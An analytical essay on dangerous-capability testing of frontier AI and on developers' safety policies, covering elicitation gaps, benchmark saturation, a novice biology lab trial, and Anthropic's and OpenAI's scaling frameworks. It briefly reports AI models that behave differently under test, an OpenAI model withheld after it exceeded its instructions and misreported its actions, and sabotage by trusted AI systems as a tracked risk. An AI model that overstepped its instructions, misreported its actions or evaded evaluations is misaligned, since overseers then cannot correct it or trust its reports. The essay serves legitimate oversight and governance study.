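In Gong's explanation, people take more risks after a positive result because HIV can no longer happen to them. A developer that finds a dangerous capability isn't in this position. Its model has not yet done the harm, and the company still faces lawsuits and a damaged reputation if it does. If anything, a finding makes carelessness more dangerous for the company, since it can't claim later that it didn't know. The selfish incentives therefore run in opposite directions:

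| Result | Person tested for HIV | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Has less to lose from risky behaviour | Has more to lose from an unrestricted release |
| Negative | Has more to protect | Has less reason to pay for safeguards |

On this reasoning, the person who gets an unexpected positive result and stops taking care corresponds to an AI developer that wrongly gets a clean result and relaxes. This is the false reassurance discussed earlier. The HIV trials provide no evidence of how often it would happen, because the people in them who got unexpected good news became safer.

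A developer might feel it had nothing to lose if it found a dangerous capability after publishing the model's weights. Further restrictions on its own service would then drive away customers and prevent little harm. It might feel the same way if the weights were stolen, because guarding them would then have less benefit.

The most worrying case involves other companies' models. Baird and colleagues describe what economists call fatalism: when enough people around them are infected, some people stop protecting themselves because they expect to catch the disease anyway. A developer could similarly reason that rivals already offer the same capability, so its own release adds almost nothing to the risk. This may even be correct for one company at a given moment, and guidelines based on marginal risk recommend this reasoning. But if two companies each release a model because they expect the other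 to do so, the capability becomes available even though each might have held back if it hadn't expected the other to release. To reason this way, a developer would need to know about its rivals' models as well as its own, so the danger comes less from testing its own model than from learning that the capability is already common.

The HIV finding that applies most easily to AI is that people whose results matched their beliefs didn't change their behaviour, as the theory of the value of information would predict. Developers follow their models closely during training and can often forecast test results. If a company expected a finding and had already allowed for it in its release plans, the finding is unlikely to change what the company does, though it may still surprise people outside.

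## How reliably do the tests find dangerous capabilities?

The product rule begins with the probability that testers detect a dangerous capability. The earlier example used 80%, but nobody has measured the real figure. To measure it, researchers would need to test a set of AI models they already knew to be dangerous and count how many the tests detected. Instead, they have a theoretical account of how detection fails and some cases in which one team got an AI to do far more than another team had.

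A test can miss a capability that is there, or it can raise a false alarm about one that isn't.

### How tests can miss a threshold

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han rank tests by the severity of the danger each one can reveal. An AI system's true level of danger is a point on that scale, but nobody can see it directly. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test reveals danger. They assume that there are no false alarms, so tests above the true level always come back negative, and the estimate can be too low but never too high.

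The quality of the tests at each level is their sensitivity rate, r. It can be read as the average number of successful detections per level of severity. To notice that an AI has passed a threshold by a distance x, testers need at least one success between the threshold and the AI's true level. If r is constant, they can expect r × x successes in that range, and the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−r × x).

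If r is 0.5 and an AI is two levels past the threshold, the probability that the testers notice is 1 − exp(−1) = 0.63, so they miss it more than a third of the time.

| Levels past the threshold | r = 0.5 | r = 2 | r = 0.5, falling to 0.1 one level past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 86% | 39% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% | 45% |
| 5 | 92% | over 99% | 59% |

The last column shows what happens if testers lack the resources to build harder tests. Even when the AI is five levels past the threshold, they fail to notice about 40% of the time. If the threshold is beyond the level where tests become sparse, the chance that they fail to notice rises above 80% in the paper's example, however good the easier tests are.

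Bova and colleagues also measure bias and lag. Bias is the average gap between the estimate and the truth. With a constant r, it settles at about 1/r, so the estimate is two levels too low if r is 0.5 and half a level too low if r is 2. Lag is the delay between crossing the threshold and detecting it. If AI systems become more dangerous by one level per period, the average lag is 1.5 periods with the weaker tests and 0.5 with the better ones, counting only the crossings that testers eventually notice. A developer that released a new system every period could put one or two dangerous ones on the market before testers noticed.

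Bova and colleagues recommend that testers with a limited budget split it between testing for dangers near the current estimate and testing around a distant threshold. If they test only near the current estimate, their errors build up over time, and if they test only around the threshold, they may not see the danger rising towards it.

The formula may overstate the benefit of repeated testing, because it assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the danger. If all the tests share a fault, such as poor prompts, a second test will probably miss whatever the first one missed. Suppose a shared fault makes the whole set of tests fail one time in five. With r at 0.5, the chance of noticing an AI five levels past the threshold falls from 92% to 73%, and more tests of the same kind could never raise it above 80%. Bova and colleagues also found it hard to work out r for real evaluations,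 so their numbers are only illustrations.

### How competition weakens testing

The first company to release a product can gain users who then attract more users, so each company has a reason to keep testing short. Bova and colleagues simulate an industry that spends heavily on new tests at first and cuts back as the rewards for speed grow. The early tests keep working for a while, and the bias in estimates of AI capabilities even shrinks. Then AI systems become too capable for the tests, and the estimates suddenly fall far below the systems' actual capabilities, just past the danger threshold. Bova and colleagues warn that this is especially dangerous if the good early results have persuaded people that they understand the risks.

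The simulation assumes that spending falls. Bova and colleagues take this assumption from models of technology races, and they describe the evidence for it in AI as tentative.

### Weak elicitation and unforeseen routes to harm

Elicitation can greatly change a test's result. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

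Developers' own safety tests provide less dramatic examples. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts, as a real user would have. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 from the next. An outside team had already got 0.51 from the older version, so changing the tester made about ten times as much difference as changing the model.

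Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than attackers at getting results from the model. Testers can retrain the model and use versions without refusal training, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a government's specialists. Attackers also have more time and can use tools invented after the tests.

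According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

Better elicitation doesn't help if nobody thinks to test for the capability. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data and might identify a biological threat no expert has considered. A dangerous capability and its precursor could also both appear between one scheduled test and the next. Agents that work together are harder still to assess. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from testing a model to testing a group of agents adds more sources of variation to the result.

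### When the tests become too easy

For years, developers could point to low scores as evidence that their models were safe. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, reports that this argument was already failing. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about faulty laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79%. Once models score near the top of a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer show that a new model lacks the skill.

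*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the biological tests of eight developers. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models already scored near the maximum on most of the public ones. Some were also poor proxies for the risk. One asks the model to find errors that its writers inserted into published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could download the correct version.

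Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, because it covers practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts, so even this test no longer provides much reassurance.

Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on such benchmarks is a good sign, while a high score is ambiguous. But a low score is a good sign only if the testers got the model to perform at its best, as the jump from 5% to 100% shows.

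Outsiders often can't judge the remaining tests, because developers publish so little about them. In one trial of whether a model could help people acquire bioweapons, people using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set the threshold at five times that score, or 125%, and did not explain whether such a score was possible. Developers have a good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but the range of possible scores would not help one. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing to show whether they had run biological tests.

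Reports also tend to omit the reasoning that leads from a score to a claim of safety. OpenAI's report on o3 gave results from four biology tests. The model was close to saturating one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, without explaining what result would have led to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below its threshold and published six multiple-choice scores, with no human scores for comparison. Either conclusion may have been correct, but readers could not tell from the published results.

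### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which tested the step that exam questions leave out. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

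The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere between a quarter and 2.6 times the rate without it.

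Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

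AI helped novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much help as the models could give. This may also have been true in the laboratory, where 40% of people with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

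### What the trial can show about newer models

Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Current models are much stronger, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

Some of the obstacles were faults in the models that newer ones may not have. When participants tried to assemble DNA, for example, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make far fewer such errors. Better models may help less with poor lab technique or contaminated samples. Real attackers would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided. But a determined group might practise for much longer than eight weeks.

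The control group remains useful because better AI doesn't change how well people do without it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would succeed, and both predictions were too high. METR argues that if a future trial finds that a newer model raises success by, say, 15 percentage points, the control group's results will make it easier to judge what the increase means for policy.

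### False alarms

Because of the gap between computer tests and laboratory work, some findings could be false alarms. Claude Opus 4 may be an example. Anthropic gave it stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its threshold for help with biological weapons. Participants in the trial used the same model and gained no significant advantage, but the results left room for a 2.6-fold improvement, so they don't rule out the capability either. Ho and Berg, writing before the trial, thought the precaution was largely justified.

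False alarms can be worth accepting. In the earlier worked example, one model in five is dangerous, restricting a dangerous model gains 75, and restricting a safe one loses 25. Suppose the test misses one dangerous model in five and flags one safe model in four. Out of 100 models, it flags 16 dangerous ones and 20 safe ones. Although most of the flagged models are safe, restricting them all gains 1,200 from the dangerous ones and loses 500 from the safe ones. Testing remains worthwhile for society unless the test flags more than 60% of safe models.

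A developer that bears only half the harm would gain 25 from restricting a dangerous model, the same amount it would lose from a false alarm. With 16 correct warnings and 20 false ones, it would do better to ignore the test, though it would act on a test that never flagged a safe model. False alarms are therefore more damaging when restriction is voluntary, because they can give the developer reason to ignore a useful test.

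Bova and colleagues describe how people working to a tight deadline may dismiss a warning as a false alarm and then design further tests to justify dismissing it. A follow-up test is more convincing if the testers state beforehand which result would confirm the warning.

### How much time and access outside testers get

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that more access for outside testers would reduce both missed findings and false alarms. Outside testers can usually prompt a model and read its answers, but they can't examine its inner workings or retrain it. They also get little technical information, so they may not know what the developer has already tried. Deeper access increases the risk of leaks, but Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage that risk with methods from other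 industries, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which files.

Testers also have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. miclchen had an AI model do the research and checked only some of it, so the details may contain errors.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
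|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of these evaluations. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

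A laboratory trial takes longer than any of these periods. Developers released four new leading models while the novices were still working, according to METR, and preparing the trial took four people more than a year. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. Developers would have to accept some extra risk between trials. The approach also works only if they can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial, which they can't do with open-weight models.

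Testers have also complained about limited time and access. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of them were getting days instead of weeks, and that several teams often had to share a single connection to a model with a cap on its use. Harder tests are also expensive. One company that wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would have had to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

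Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short periods and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A developer can also leave a tester out. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The institute's earlier tests had led Anthropic to change its safeguards.

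Some testers now want a permanent place inside the AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) agrees with METR that tests just before release come too late, and adds that outsiders need the same access as employees. Anthropic pledged to provide this access in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

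## What do developers' own safety policies oblige them to do after a finding?

The main frontier safety policies call for safeguards after a finding, and several also call for halting the model's development or release if the danger is severe enough. The developer itself judges whether it is. In 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop, which it replaced with much narrower ones in February 2026.

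A full policy sets out thresholds, tests and planned responses, names who decides and who checks, and explains how the company can change the policy. Readers easily overlook the rules for changing it, but a company that can rewrite a promise whenever it likes has promised less than the text suggests.

### Where the policies came from

METR's team proposed the general form of these policies in September 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Under the proposal, a developer would state which capabilities its current protections could handle, and at what point it would stop scaling up or deploying its models until the protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

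At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement announced by the British and South Korean governments. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the agreement has no penalties.

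### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

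Anthropic had already loosened other promises by then. In 2023 it said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped this promise in March 2025, saying the commitment added needless complexity, and released its first ASL-3 model two months later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a spokesperson who, when asked about the change, called the 2023 policy "outdated".

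In two cases, Anthropic responded to a breach of its own policy by relaxing the rule. Its page of policy updates (2026) lists four cases in which it fell short during the first year. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. Another set of tests was not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required, and the next version dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in all four cases, and its reasons for the changes were sensible, since rushed tests are worse and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably.

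### How version 3.0 changed the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter measures are now in the second group. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the example of RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft. GovAI also points out that Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place.

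The company's reason is competition. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

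Karnofsky led the rewrite, and his earlier case for if-then commitments had allowed for an escape clause of this kind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause regardless of what others did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

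Critics reply that this was more than an impression. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post argues that the old text was clearly unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant its promises to depend on other companies, it could have said so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that people relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. But he credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance.

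I think Anthropic is right that a lone pause might achieve little if a careless rival is close behind. But the change removes the restriction when competition makes it most valuable, and if every developer reasons this way, nobody pauses. Still, if Anthropic was never going to keep the promise in those conditions, outsiders are better off knowing that now than learning it after a dangerous capability is found.

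### What Anthropic's policy now requires

The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It describes four kinds of dangerous capability and presents the company's own plan alongside its recommendation for the industry.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
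| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND Level 4 |
| Sabotage by a widely trusted AI system | Report on the system's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
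| Automating AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, research stronger security, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers states, insiders and the AI system itself |

Nothing in the middle column requires Anthropic to stop. The only promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors, and they apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. So a finding that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, however serious, doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay.

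Even for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

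Neither promise applies when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Suppose Anthropic finds that its new model can automate AI research, and a competitor is two months behind with weak safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitor isn't safe, so the policy lets Anthropic continue. The appendix says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but pausing in those cases remains optional.

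The threshold has also proved hard to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if training normally becomes nine times as effective in a year, it would have to become 81 times as effective.

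In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that figure compares progress with and without AI's help, it would not be enough to cross the threshold.

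### Who decides, and who can object

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's assessment of a risk is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals already create similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the decision first.

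Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and at least 200 employees see the full text. It must get an outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information that a reasonable outsider would need. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but can't block a release. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

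Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five between February and July 2026. Some recent changes made the policy stricter. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

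Mowshowitz concludes in his second post on version 3 that the document is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That seems true of most of it, but plans can still get results. Anthropic's roadmap, a list of safety goals that the policy describes as public but not binding, included a new system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders who look for such flaws for rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, though it judged its own success.

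### OpenAI's policy and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) goes further than Anthropic's policy in one respect. It sets two main thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of capability it tracks. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified them.

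OpenAI can also relax its rules in response to a competitor. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as this doesn't raise the overall level of risk. OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company announced that it would rewrite the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which increases the computing they need by about 20%. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that Astra's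 abilities and the Hugging Face incident had made stronger protection during training more urgent.

Since then OpenAI has described parts of a new system but does not seem to have published a replacement for the framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading model's reinforcement learning, the stage when it learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

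According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model needed to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. The first review addresses METR's complaint that tests before release come too late. But OpenAI runs both reviews itself, and it says only that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

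### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set "critical capability levels" and call for a review of the safety case before the general release of a model that reaches one. They recommend many of their measures to the whole industry and say that these measures protect society only if other developers adopt them too. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later.

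Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 had a clearer rule about stopping. Meta would halt development of a model at the "critical" risk level if it couldn't reduce the danger, and would not release a model at the "high" level. But a model counted as critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a rival already offered the same capability, Meta's model might no longer meet that definition, so the policy could have the same effect as an explicit competitor clause.

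xAI's 2025 framework relied more on numbers, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. A numerical target is easier to check than a "strong argument", but this one measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and not how much harm it could do if someone got past the refusals.

| Policy | Must the developer ever stop? | Can a competitor's conduct loosen the rule? |
|---|---|---|
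| Anthropic (July 2026) | Only for models that can automate AI research, and only in two competitive situations | Yes, a close and careless rival removes the duty to delay |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Yes, at the Critical level until it has defined adequate safeguards | Yes, if OpenAI judges that overall risk won't rise |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | It should hold back general release until a review approves the safety case | Partly, since it ties many measures to what others do |
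| Meta (February 2025) | Yes, at the critical level if it can't reduce the risk | In effect, because the danger must be unique to its model |

None of these policies gives an outsider the power to enforce it. (Some laws now attach duties to published frameworks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to meet them.)

### Promises to let outsiders in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was improving faster than companies could make it safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The evaluators would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments,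 report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but unlike those supervisors, they have no regulator's powers behind them and can only report what they find.

OpenAI promised to match this commitment, but its detailed terms were narrower. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that OpenAI offered "proportionate" access, within limits set by law, security and intellectual property, for evaluations whose scope both sides had agreed on in advance. Fixing the scope beforehand makes evaluators less likely to find a problem that nobody suspected.

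Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic, like OpenAI, has not delivered the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

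The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, extends a weaker version of this idea to more companies. The signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It may help most at companies that had made no such promise, but it doesn't require anyone to restrict a model when an auditor objects.

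Embedded evaluators can still make it harder for a company to break a voluntary policy quietly. Outsiders otherwise learn of a breach mostly when the company admits it or an employee speaks up. A company that ignores an embedded evaluator's finding has to expect that someone independent will know and may publish it. This gives the company more reason to keep its promises, but it does not strengthen promises the company has already weakened.

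### New promises in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limiting how fast AI systems can improve their successors. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which it called an experiment and said it might lengthen.

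Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half. Still, the 14-day rule has an advantage over most of Anthropic's policy because it doesn't depend on a test result or on what competitors do, and an embedded evaluator could easily check it.

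On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared industry standards under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its competitor clauses, which require "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' models and safeguards. It acknowledges in the policy that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a clause applies.

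### How independent assessors score the policies

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Independent experts grade each company on dozens of indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, using public documents and the company's survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite and depend on the experts' judgement of what a good policy would contain.

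Such a scorecard mainly measures what a company has written down and disclosed, so a company that ignores a strict policy could outscore one that follows a modest policy. Measuring compliance requires access to internal records, and so far most of that evidence has come from the companies themselves, as with Anthropic's list of its own lapses. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a partial exception. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methods behind one report but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was low.

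## What have developers done when a test showed a dangerous capability?

In most documented cases, the developer released the model with extra safeguards, and sometimes limited its most dangerous abilities to approved users. Developers have also withheld models, but in the clearest examples they did so because a model overstepped its instructions or the filters meant to block misuse weren't good enough, rather than because a test showed a dangerous capability.

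After a test shows a dangerous capability, a developer can withhold the model, limit it to approved users, release it with safeguards or release it without restriction. The table sorts the main cases since May 2025 by these responses. Almost everything known about these cases comes from the developers.

| Model | Finding | Response | Length of any delay | Who made the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
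| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Might give significant help with biological weapons | Safeguarded | Not given | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | "High" capability in biology | Safeguarded | Not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | "High" capability in cybersecurity | Safeguarded | Not given | OpenAI |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Skilled at exploiting software flaws | Mythos 5 limited, Fable 5 safeguarded | Not given | Anthropic |
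| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | "Critical" capability in cybersecurity | Safeguarded, with advanced cyber abilities limited | 27 days from first warning to first release | OpenAI, with partial support from an outside tester |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (September 2026) | "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity | Safeguarded | Not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | Exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions | Withheld | Open-ended | OpenAI |
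| Unnamed Anthropic models (November 2026) | Misuse filters below the company's standard | Withheld | Open-ended | Anthropic |

### Releases with extra safeguards

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its ASL-3 protections. All its earlier models had ASL-2 protections, which include training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 makes misuse harder and aims to keep the weights from sophisticated attackers other than governments. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 unless the company could show that a model was well below the capability threshold, so it had to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 even though its result for the model was uncertain.

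The test doesn't fully explain these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already started work on them because it expected one of its next few models to reach the threshold. But Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and gave it only ASL-2 protections. The two models had the same kinds of training data, and Anthropic protected them differently because it had assessed their capabilities differently. This is fairly good evidence that the assessment affected Anthropic's conduct, though not that it prevented any harm.

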